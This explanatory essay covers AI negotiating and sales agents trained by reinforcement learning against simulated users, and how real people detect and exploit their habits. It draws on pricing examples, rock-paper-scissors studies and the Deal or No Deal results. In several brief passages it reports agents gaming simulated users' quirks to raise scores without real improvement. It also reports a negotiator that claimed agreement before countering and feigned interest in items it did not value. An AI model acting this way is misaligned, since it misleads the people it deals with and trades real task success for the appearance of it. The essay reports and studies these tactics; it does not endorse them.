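# How people learn to exploit AI agents trained on simulated users

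## Training an agent against a simulated person, and what real people do differently

Some AI agents talk to people to bargain over a price, tutor a pupil, sell something or settle a complaint. Developers often train and test such an agent on conversations with a *simulated user*, a program that plays the customer, pupil or negotiator. Today this is usually a second language model with instructions about what the person wants. Once the agent is deployed, its *counterpart* (whoever it is talking to) is a human. People behave differently from the simulator from the first message. Some also come back, notice what the agent tends to do, act on it and tell others.

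### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely by changing the agent's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next word.

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a customer service agent this way at the Chinese company Meituan. The agent can look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database, and OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the customer. After a conversation of at most 30 turns, a program checks whether the agent has completed the task under the company's rules and gives a score of 1 if it has and 0 if not. A score for the result of a whole conversation is called an *outcome reward*. The benchmark that supplied the tasks also checked whether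 the agent had told the customer certain facts, but Zhao and colleagues dropped that check because it got in the way of learning to use the database.

The adjustment works by comparison. The agent attempts each task eight times, and each attempt's score $r_i$ turns into an advantage relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then takes small steps that make what the agent wrote in the successful conversations more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely. Only the agent's own words count in this update. GPT-4o is not updated, so it is a *fixed simulator*, a simulated user whose way of behaving does not change in response to the agent's habits.

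Training against a simulated customer raises scores. On a revised set of retail tasks, the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained completed 50.2% at first, 58.2% after a preliminary round of learning from example conversations, and 67.3% after reinforcement learning. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, used the model DeepSeek-V3 as the customer and raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's score on airline tasks from 58.0% to 69.5%. Both groups tested with a different simulated customer, GPT-4.1, than they had used in training. This guards against an agent merely memorising one partner, though the new partner is still a language model.

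Bargaining suits an outcome reward especially well, because the result is a price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer agent on the share of the bargaining room that it won:

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price. With a budget of 100 and a cost of 60, a deal at 70 scores 0.75. Paying the full 100 scores 0, as does walking away, and offering more than the budget scores −1. The seller was another language model. To keep it consistent, the researchers had software step in whenever it was about to sell below cost, so the buyer could not profit from the mistake. Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its whole budget. Training against this one seller soon taught it to open very low. For a while its offers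 were so low that talks kept collapsing, but it then learned to argue better for its prices.

Zhao and colleagues list cost, complexity, privacy and access as obstacles to collecting real conversations. Speed matters as much, since their settings (165 tasks, eight attempts each, 25 passes through the set) require about 33,000 conversations for one training run. Training on real people would also expose customers to a half-trained agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes improvement before any contact with real users as a critical use of simulators.

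Simulated users have quirks, such as agreeing with the agent when it is wrong. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent in training can exploit these quirks to win the simulated user's approval without getting better at the task.

### A seller that lowers its price

A second problem would remain even if the simulator perfectly copied a person meeting the agent for the first time. A small invented market can illustrate it.

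A seller agent has a good that costs it 60. Each simulated buyer privately values the good at 80, 90 or 100, with equal probability, and accepts the first price at or below that value. One possible policy is to open at 100 and drop the price by 10 after each refusal, to a floor of 70. A buyer who values the good at 100 accepts the first price, one who values it at 90 accepts the second, and one who values it at 80 accepts the third. Each buyer pays what the good is worth to them, and the seller earns 30 on average.

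The agent could instead keep its price fixed. At 80, everybody buys and the profit is 20. At 90, two in three buy at a profit of 30 each, so the average is also 20. At 100, the average is 13.3. Training on profit therefore leads the agent to use the falling price.

If buyers learn the schedule, either by coming back or from someone who has, they refuse three times and pay 70.

| Buyer's value | Falling price, buyer new to it | Falling price, buyer knows it | Single price of 80 | Single price of 90 |
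|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average profit | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If a share $q$ of the buyers has learned the schedule, the falling price earns $30(1-q) + 10q = 30 - 20q$, which is more than the single price's 20 only while $q$ is below one half. The single price still earns 20 because a buyer who knows it will never move gains nothing by waiting. Refusing three times to reach 70 is an example of *gaming*, using a learned habit of the agent to get a result its operator did not intend. Shoppers have long done something similar with clothes shops that hold their sales in the same weeks every year. They have to wait for months and may find their size gone, whereas holding out against a chat agent takes three short messages.

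In game theory, a *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given behaviour of the other side. The falling price is the seller's best response to buyers who take the first acceptable offer, and waiting for 70 is the buyers' best response to the falling price. A best response is comparatively easy to find when the other side's behaviour is fixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that fixing one side's policy reduces a complicated game between several learners to a problem for a single learner in an unchanging environment, which a small network can solve. So an agent in training can easily learn to exploit a fixed simulator, and the public can easily learn to exploit the agent if it stays fixed after release.

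*Exploitability* is how much less a policy earns than the safest available policy when the opponent knows the policy and responds as well as possible. The safest policy for this seller guarantees 20 because, by a standard result in pricing theory, no selling rule earns more from a single buyer who knows the rule than the best fixed price does. The falling price earns 10 from such buyers, so its exploitability is 10. Other authors use different baselines, so the baseline needs checking whenever someone quotes a figure. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) defines exploitability as what the other player could gain by switching to a best response. That comes to 20 here, because buyers who used to pay their full value now keep 10, 20 or 30 of it.

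Nobody can calculate the most a person could win against an agent in a real conversation by listing every possible exchange. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) faced the same difficulty with large games in *Approximate Exploitability*, so they trained an opponent against the finished agent and measured how much it won. The result is a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more.

No simulated buyer in the example refuses 80, so the seller never offers 70 in training, and the score doesn't depend on that last step. A schedule that stopped at 80 would earn the same 30 in training and would still earn 20 from buyers who knew it, which makes it as safe as the single price. Because the outcome reward is the same for both schedules, which one a real training run ended with would depend on the habits the model had before training.

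*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sophisticated version of this seller. The agent was trained to bargain with several simulated buyers at once, each with a hidden budget, and has too few messages to pursue every conversation to the end. Its reward is the surplus from the deal. It learned to set high reference prices and to probe for the buyer with the most to spend. Only the seller learns, and each buyer sees only its own conversation. The researchers report that the strategy holds up against unfamiliar bargaining styles and budgets, but buyers with unfamiliar styles are still newcomers, and the falling price works on newcomers.

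### Mismatch and adaptation

Write $J$ for the agent's average score. The drop between the training room and a population that has got to know the agent splits in two:

$$J(\text{simulator}) - J(\text{people after } t \text{ meetings}) = \big[J(\text{simulator}) - J(\text{people at first meeting})\big] + \big[J(\text{people at first meeting}) - J(\text{people after } t \text{ meetings})\big]$$

The first bracket is *mismatch*, the difference between the agent's score with the simulator and its score with people meeting it for the first time. The second is *adaptation*, the further change in score as people learn how the agent behaves while the agent stays the same. The algebra is trivial, because the first-meeting score is added and then subtracted, so it cancels. Separating the two brackets is useful because they have different causes.

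Suppose one in five real newcomers leaves on hearing the opening price of 100, however much they value the good. The seller's average profit with newcomers is then 24 instead of the 30 the simulator predicted, so mismatch is 6. Later, everyone knows the price schedule, stays to the end and pays 70. Profit falls to 10, so adaptation is 14. A better simulator, with buyers who sometimes leave, would have predicted the 24. But no simulator that copies only people's first encounters, however accurately, would have removed the loss of 14 from adaptation.

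There is good evidence that simulated users differ from real people in ways that affect training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of one writing and chat assistant that differed only in the simulated user. The copy that practised on a language model instructed to act like a user raised its score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, as judged by other language models. Then 283 people compared pairs of assistants over at least five turns. They preferred the trained copy to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time. A copy trained with a simulator that had itself learned from real users' messages won 58.1%. The judges' scores and the win rates are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure the mismatch, but a 20-point gain with the simulator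 led to no detectable gain with people. Suh and colleagues attribute this to a simulated user that was too predictable. Comparisons with human customers also suggest a mismatch. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), for example, found simulated customers too uniform and cooperative.

Much current work tries to make simulated users behave more like real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator built from human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with a frozen copy of it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, as the simulated user. This held when they were tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users.

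*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for what happens when releasing a policy leads other people to change their behavior, which alters the conditions under which the policy was good. A seasonal rise in demand would also make a trained agent perform worse, but it would happen whether or not the agent was released. The paper adds that stronger policies may provoke larger shifts. This fits the seller, since the schedule that was most profitable in training was also the one buyers had most reason to learn.

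People adjust to software when they expect to benefit. In a laboratory experiment on recommendation algorithms, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants, including older and supposedly naive users, changed their behaviour to get better suggestions. About 47% self-reported doing so in ordinary life. However, steering recommendations is a milder form of strategic behaviour than beating a negotiator.

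Adaptation does not always hurt. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave 1,893 people at least ten tries each at reproducing a picture with an image generator. People using DALL-E 3 came closer than those using the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's instructions on DALL-E 3, they recovered only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different instructions once they had seen what DALL-E 3 could do. Learning raised the score because user and system wanted the same thing, so adaptation would come out negative in the formula above. A buyer and a seller, by contrast, want opposite things on price, and one gains what the other loses.

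### Measuring adaptation, and how selection gets in the way

Jahani and colleagues could separate their two effects by replaying old inputs, because each prompt to an image generator can be run on its own. Conversations can't be replayed this way, since what a person writes next depends on what the agent has just written. To separate mismatch from adaptation, researchers have to bring the same people back to talk to the same unchanged agent over repeated sessions, using its score with the simulator as the baseline. A single session with strangers, like the one Suh and colleagues ran, measures only mismatch.

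People may improve for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as practice at the task, so some participants should play against a different partner. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for example, 234 people played long series of a cooperation game against either a chatbot or another person, with the same software and rules.

Companies rarely have such a clean set-up. Their records cover whoever turned up, so they can be affected by *selection*, a change in who uses the agent as people who profit from it return and others leave. In the seller example, suppose that no buyer learns anything. Of 100 buyers in the first month, 75 take the first acceptable price, giving a profit of 30 each, and 25 are hagglers who turn down the first three offers from any seller, giving a profit of 10 each. The average profit is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25. The ordinary buyers paid all that the good was worth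 to them, so only 25 of them return, while all the hagglers do. In the second month the average profit falls to 20, as it might if buyers had adapted, but no individual has changed. If the company had followed individual buyers, it would have seen that the ordinary ones who returned still paid full value.

Selection can also hide adaptation. If the people who learned the schedule bought what they needed and left, the average over those who remain would look healthy.

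Companies that run websites have faced these problems for years. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a price rise that increases revenue at first but later drives customers away, and lists survivorship and selection bias among the problems that undermine long experiments. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), from Microsoft, notes that an effect can drift over time for several reasons, including user learning, and estimates the part due to learning by comparing how differences between groups change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), from Google, measures how people's readiness to click on ads changes with experience, and says that much of its method would work for other questions. The research paper it summarizes, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the quality of the ads people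 had already seen or clicked drove the change.

A natural way to measure how much people learn about a conversational agent is to choose at random who gets early access, then compare people who have used it many times with newcomers in the same week. Seasons and news affect both groups, so the remaining difference is due to learning, provided that few people drop out. However, some newcomers may already know how the agent behaves, for example because they read on a forum that its fourth offer is always 70. They make the newcomers look more like the experienced users, so the comparison understates how much people have learned.

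## Laboratory games: which patterns in a bot people discover and use

People have to notice a pattern in an agent's behavior before they can exploit it. In ordinary conversation, nobody knows how many patterns there are, so it is hard to say which ones people miss. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a researcher can program the opponent to follow a pattern and then measure how long players take to find it.

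The safest policy in rock-paper-scissors is also known, and it is to choose at random with each move equally likely. Both sides playing this way is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that this strategy is the only one guaranteed to avoid exploitation, and that people are poor at behaving randomly.

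### Fixed bots

Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, had students play 300 rounds against a bot. Brockbank (2023), in *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions*, reports the study in full, in the version submitted to the journal. In the first experiment, 217 students each played one of seven bots. The researchers wrote a fixed rule for each bot rather than training it. In every round, the bot played the move its rule picked 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. Students knew that they would face the same opponent throughout, but not that it was a program. They saw both moves after each round and finished the game in less than twelve minutes on average.

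The rules differed in how much of the past they used. Four bots used one earlier move. Two cycled through rock, paper and scissors, one forwards and one backwards. The third copied the student's last move, and the fourth played the move that would beat it. Two further bots also used the result of the last round. One of them repeated its move after a win, switched to the move that beats its previous one after a loss, and switched to the move that loses to its previous one after a tie. The most complicated bot based its choice on the combination of the last result and its own last switch, which makes nine cases.

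| What the bot's next move depended on | Students' average win rate | When they beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier move (four bots) | 59.1% to 66.5% | Early, and for most of the game |
| Its last move and the last result (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% | Only in the last 100 rounds |
| Its last switch and the last result (one bot) | 34.1% | Never |

A random player would win 33.3% of rounds against any of the seven bots, and a player who knew the bot's rule would win 90%, so the bots are equally exploitable. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, random play guarantees an average of 0, while each bot loses 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 per round to an opponent who knows its rule. Yet students exploited four of the bots heavily and gained nothing against the most complicated one. In practice, people may win far less than an agent's exploitability would allow. The students did not lack data, since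 each would have seen every one of the nine cases about 33 times if the cases had come up equally often.

People may benefit from an agent's habit well before they can describe it. Students who made some progress against the two intermediate bots hadn't learned the whole rule, and in the last 100 rounds they won reliably only after a tie. Brockbank suggests that steady habits in the students' own moves could explain this, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose a student always plays rock against the bot that repeats its move after a win. After a tie on rock, the bot switches to scissors and loses. It then switches back to rock, which gives another tie. The student keeps alternating between ties and wins without having worked anything out, until the bot deviates from its rule, as it does 5% of the time, and plays paper. The bot then keeps winning with paper until its next deviation. Over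 a long game, a student who always plays rock wins only a third of the rounds. But a student who repeats a move after wins and ties, and answers a loss with whatever beats the bot's last move, wins about 49%.

### Bots that looked for patterns in the students

In the second experiment, another 192 students played 300 rounds against bots designed to exploit them. Each of the eight bots counted the student's past choices and played the move that would beat the student's most likely next one. The two simplest bots kept three counts each, for example how often the student repeated a move, switched to the one that beats it or switched to the one that loses to it. Three bots kept nine counts each and the other three kept 27, separating the student's choices by what had happened in the previous round or two.

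All three bots with 27 counts beat the students. Only 8 of 46 students at least broke even against the two that won by the largest margins. The bots with nine counts roughly drew with the students in two cases and lost in the third. The two crudest bots lost, with 39 of 47 students coming out ahead.

Students could beat a bot that was learning about them because it always learned in the same way. One of the crudest bots tallied how each student's move related to the bot's own last move. Against this bot, students leaned more on patterns relative to their *own* last move, which it did not track. In Brockbank's simulations, about 36% of simulated players who stuck to one such pattern for the whole game averaged 0.2 more wins than losses per round. About 10% lost every round, and most of the rest broke even. The real students must therefore have used the pattern selectively, dropping it when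 it failed. It is less clear how they beat the other crude bot, because no simple pattern beat it in the simulations.

### Language models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how four language models played against all 15 bots with the published human data from 411 people. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot in late 2025. In every round, the model received the rules and the complete history so far.

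Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the fixed bots' patterns much sooner, though people's win rates eventually reached a similar level. The three models also did notably better against the two intermediate bots, from which people had gained little. Like the students, however, they failed against the nine-case bot. The fourth model, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history. Against the two most successful adaptive bots, people did worse than random play would have, while the three stronger models did slightly better.

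To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used an automated search for short computer programs that predict each player's next move. The simplest program that predicted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move and recorded which of the player's own moves had worked after each combination of previous moves. The programs for the three stronger models kept a similar record but also tracked which move the opponent tended to play after its previous move (or, for GPT 5.1, its previous two moves). If the program for people is a fair description, they win more by remembering what worked in a situation than by predicting the opponent. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict choices well without working the way the player's mind does.

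These results suggest that a language model told to look for patterns might expose some of an agent's habits faster than a group of human testers would. But it would be a poor stand-in for customers, since it would find habits that most of them would miss. Wang and colleagues also urge caution about studies that use language models as simulated users.

### Being able to exploit and being willing to

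The students' task was to win, so they had no reason to hold back. Outside the laboratory, people who could take advantage of an agent may choose not to. Economists study that choice with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) uses a version in which the two players get 0.60 each if both cooperate and 0.20 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.00 and the cooperator gets nothing.

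A player might defect for fear that the other player will, or to collect the 1.00 from someone they expect to cooperate. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated these motives by asking people what they expected. In nine experiments, participants played games of this kind with either another person or an AI agent. They expected the AI agent to be about as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it and took advantage of its cooperation more often, so distrust can't explain the difference.

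The size of this effect depends on where people live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared players in Japan and the United States. The American players exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative people, while the Japanese players treated the two much alike. So what a company learns about how customers treat its agent in one country may not hold in another.

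The cooperation games test whether people are willing to exploit a bot, but not whether they can discover how, because the rules tell players exactly what they will gain by defecting. Rock-paper-scissors tests discovery but not willingness. In the market from the previous section, where a seller agent cuts its price after each refusal, the share $q$ of buyers who hold out for 70 can't be larger than the share who know the price schedule or the share who are willing to use it. The rock-paper-scissors results suggest that many people would find such a schedule, and the cooperation games suggest that many would feel free to use it, but neither kind of experiment measures how many would do both.

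### Is an agent that keeps learning safer?

A fixed agent loses to people who have learned its habits. The finest-grained rock-paper-scissors bots suggest that letting the agent learn too can protect it, but in other games adapting quickly is a weakness. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows why with a market example.

Two firms sell the same good, which costs each of them 1/2 per unit to make. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, so the first firm's profit is

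$$q_1\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q_1 - q_2\right)$$

If each firm produces 1/6, neither can earn more by changing its output while the other's stays the same. This is the Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

Suppose a person runs the first firm and a program runs the second, and the program immediately switches to whatever output is best against the person's. That output is $q_2 = (\tfrac{1}{2} - q_1)/2$, so the program produces less when the person produces more. The person's profit is then $q_1(\tfrac{1}{2} - q_1)/2$, which is largest at $q_1 = 1/4$. The program cuts its output to 1/8, and the person earns 1/32 (about 0.031) while the program earns 1/64 (about 0.016). This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side, the leader, makes its best choice given that the other side, the follower, will respond as well as it can. By always responding perfectly, the program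 makes the person the leader and loses 44% of its profit.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested whether people end up as leaders in practice. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size was the person's cost, which depended on the mouse position $h$ and on a number or pair of numbers $m$ that the machine controlled. The machine had a cost of its own, $c_M$, and kept adjusting $m$ to reduce it:

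$$m_{t+1} = m_t - \alpha \frac{\partial c_M}{\partial m}$$

The machine's adaptation rate $\alpha$ took five values, from 0 (it never moved) to 1 (it jumped immediately to its best response). In the main version, 30 people played 25-second trials, four at each rate. The program flipped the screen's axes between trials so that players could not memorise a good position.

The two equilibria differ in what the person takes into account. With a single number for each side, they satisfy

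$$\text{Nash: } \frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{human-led Stackelberg: } \frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial c_H}{\partial m}\frac{dm}{dh} = 0$$

where $c_H$ is the person's cost and $dm/dh$ is how far the machine's best response shifts when the person moves. When the machine adapts slowly, a small movement of the mouse shows the person only the first term, since $m$ has barely changed. When it adapts quickly, the circle already reflects the machine's response, so a person who simply looks for the smallest circle takes that response into account without knowing about it.

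The results fit this account. People ended near the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 0.001 and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, where their costs were lower, at 0.1. At 0.01 they ended about halfway between the two. They became leaders by trial and error, with no instructions about strategy. In a second experiment, another 30 people also saw a map of what nearby positions would cost if the machine did not move. Their choices shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, perhaps because the map encouraged them to treat the machine as stationary.

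The experiment can't show whether the machine does worse when it is led, because the researchers' formula gives it the same cost at both equilibria. The formula also puts the machine's lowest possible cost halfway between them, which explains why the machine did best at the middle rate in this game. That result is therefore not evidence that agents in general should adapt at a moderate speed.

People can also gain by misleading their own learning agents. Kolumbus and Nisan study users who each have a program play a game for them. Each program minimises regret, meaning that over time it does about as well as if it had always played the best single action. In the market example, a firm whose real cost is 1/2 can tell its agent that the cost is 3/8. The agent then produces 1/4, so the false report commits the firm to producing more than its real cost justifies. The rival's agent learns to cut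 its output to 1/8, and the firm's true profit rises to 1/32, the same as the leader earned above.

For games in which one player has a dominant strategy (an action that is best whatever the other side does), the paper proves a general version. If the Stackelberg outcome differs from the equilibrium under honest reports, that player gains by misreporting, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. But users can end up worse off when they all misreport. If both firms understate their costs as far as is profitable, each reports 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, less than the 1/36 it would have earned if both had been honest. In another of the paper's examples, both users end up better off than if they had been honest.

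An agent's ability to lead as well as respond matters more than how fast it learns. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared eight learning algorithms, each playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Only three settled into a stable pattern within 100 rounds, and two of those settled on mutual defection. The third, S++, learned to cooperate. It chooses among strategies that lead and strategies that follow. The researchers then had 58 people play four games of at least 50 rounds with various partners, without telling them which were human. S++ earned about as much from people as people earned from each other, while a quick learner that mainly responded to its partner's behaviour earned less.

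So whether learning helps a bot depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a bot that learns to predict people's moves beats them. In the market, a player who commits to a large output gains because the other side adapts to it. Haggling is closer to the market. If the seller agent from the previous section kept learning from refusals, buyers who consistently held out could teach it to open at 70.

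### From rounds to conversations

The seller's falling price is the kind of pattern students found easily, because each new price depends only on the last one. But buyers get less information than the students did. A rock-paper-scissors player sees the opponent's move in every round, while a buyer who accepts the opening price of 100 never learns that the next price would have been 90. In an ordinary purchase, buyers with the lowest budgets learn the most, because they have to refuse twice before they can buy.

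In other ways, a conversation gives people more clues than a laboratory game does. Brockbank points out that rock-paper-scissors leaves little room for reasoning about what an opponent wants or believes, which is how people usually predict each other. A customer can guess that a sales agent is meant to close the deal, test the guess by threatening to leave, or ask whether there is a discount. The students failed to find the nine-case rule partly because they could not have inferred it from any goal. A complicated habit that follows from an obvious goal might be much easier to find.

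The rounds also came quickly, and everyone played in a single sitting, so these experiments show how fast people learn while they are paying attention, but not what they retain. A customer may speak to an agent twice a year and forget in between what worked the last time.

Each student also played alone, so the average win rate of 41% shows how well a typical person does when they have to discover a pattern unaided, whereas customers can read about it. Making an agent's rule more complicated would slow down the typical customer, but it would not reduce what someone who had the rule could take. The nine-case bot kept all the students at chance, but it would still lose 90% of its rounds to anyone who knew its rule.

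## Deal or No Deal: a negotiator trained against a fixed model, then tested on people

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained a program to negotiate by having it practise against a simulated person, then tested it on real people. The programs were tiny compared with today's language models, but the experiment is still useful because *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues) reports the negotiator's scores against both kinds of partner, so readers can work out how much of the training gain carried over.

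### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players split five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player privately learns what the items are worth to them, and all the items together are always worth 10 points to each. Some items have value for both players, so they can't both get 10. They negotiate in ordinary English until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns they may also give up, which scores 0 for both. This 0 is each player's *reservation value*, the score a negotiator gets without a deal.

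Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average. They earned 15 cents per conversation and another 5 cents for the maximum score.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these conversations word by word. It wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise. They then let one copy of it practise against another. Only the first copy learned, and each word it wrote got credit according to how the negotiation ended:

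$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the conversation, $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is its running average score and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.72. After every four updates based on these credits, the researchers made one imitation update on the human conversations.

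The researchers kept the second copy of the model fixed because, when they updated both copies, the language diverged from the way people write. This is unsurprising, since a score for items won doesn't require either copy to be intelligible to people.

Lewis and colleagues also tried planning ahead. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five complete continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. This requires no reinforcement learning, but it also relies on a simulated person, because the agent has to predict its partner's replies.

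### How much of the gain survived

The table shows average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0. The fixed model is the imitation model the negotiator trained against, though the test used new sets of items.

| Version of the agent | Fixed model: agent's score | Fixed model: partner's score | Fixed model: deals | People: agent's score | People: partner's score | People: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
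| Imitation only | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Compared with the agent trained only to imitate, reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the fixed model but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Planning ahead raised it by 1.9 points against the model and by 0.5, about a quarter as much, against people. The agent that used both gained the most against the model, 2.9 points, but scored 0.1 below the imitation-only agent against people. The published scores have no error margins, so differences of a few tenths may be noise, but if much of the 2.9-point gain had carried over to people, it should have been visible.

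The paper's summary is more favourable. It says that the agent with both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, and that agents trained on their goals did better with people than agents trained to imitate. The second claim holds for completed deals, where the agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points with people, against 6.2 for the imitator. At the imitator's rate of agreement, those better deals would have added about 1.4 points per conversation, but agreement fell from 76.5% to 57.2%, which lost about 1.5. Outscoring the other person is also a poor measure of success for the agent's owner, since part of the lead came from making both sides worse off.

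### Why people walked away

The agent with both methods bargained harder. Its conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitator, and it often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. Lewis and colleagues found that this tactic worked better against the fixed model than against people, who often preferred to take nothing rather than give in. The agent also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its partners. The researchers suggest it learned to do this because people in the original conversations rarely kept bargaining after such words.

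Some of the agent's tactics were more cunning. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth points to the agent, but it opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person objected, it conceded four books, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10.

The drop in the agent's score from the simulator to people grows as the agent makes more use of the simulator. It is 0.7 for imitation alone, 2.1 for planning, 2.8 for reinforcement learning and 3.7 for both. If people were simply harder opponents, every version would have lost about the same amount.

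But people were also learning during the conversation. Someone who leaves after hearing the same demand for the fourth time has noticed the agent's habit and acted on it. This still counts as mismatch, because it happens at a first meeting. A practice partner that left after a few repetitions would have taught the agent to stop repeating itself. The fixed model did respond to the agent's messages, but in the way people had responded to each other, and presumably few of those people were this stubborn.

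The experiment can't show how results would change as people met the agent repeatedly. The researchers told participants that their partner was human, and few seemed to realise otherwise, so they had no reason to look for a program's habits. The paper also does not break the scores down by how often a worker had already faced the agent. Experience could raise or lower the agent's score. People who learned that it never gives way might start accepting its terms, because any item of value is worth more than the 0 they would score without a deal, and this would raise its score. But if they learned that its first demands were inflated, they might stop treating its concessions as favours, which could lower it.

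If the test paid the same as the original conversations, a worker who refused a bad deal gave up points but almost no money, because only the maximum score earned the extra 5 cents. People with more money at stake might be less willing to refuse a bad deal. The 43% of conversations that ended without a deal are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer or supplier would walk away.

### Language models as practice partners

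Researchers no longer need thousands of human conversations to teach an agent to write fluently. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained their buyer against an off-the-shelf language model acting as the seller. But today's models may be even less inclined to walk away than the fixed model of 2017 was. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that nine models bargaining with each other over supply contracts agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites experiments by Kirshner and colleagues in which models were more likely than people to reach a deal. An agent practising against such a model would therefore rarely lose a deal by asking too much. The high rate doesn't prove that the models bargain badly, since agreeing is often the right choice when there is money to be made.

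Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared existing records of people bargaining over a house with four small OpenAI models, each playing both buyer and seller. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither was told the other's limit. To compare concessions, the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

$$y = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

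Here $y$ is the offer at turn $x$, $d$ is the price around which the offers centre, $b$ is half of the total movement, $a$ is the speed of the concessions and $c$ sets their timing. People made most of their concessions in a short burst. Their offers centred near $230,000, and their median deal was $230,000. As buyers, all four models made offers centred on $225,000, and GPT-4.1-mini conceded at a steady pace throughout.

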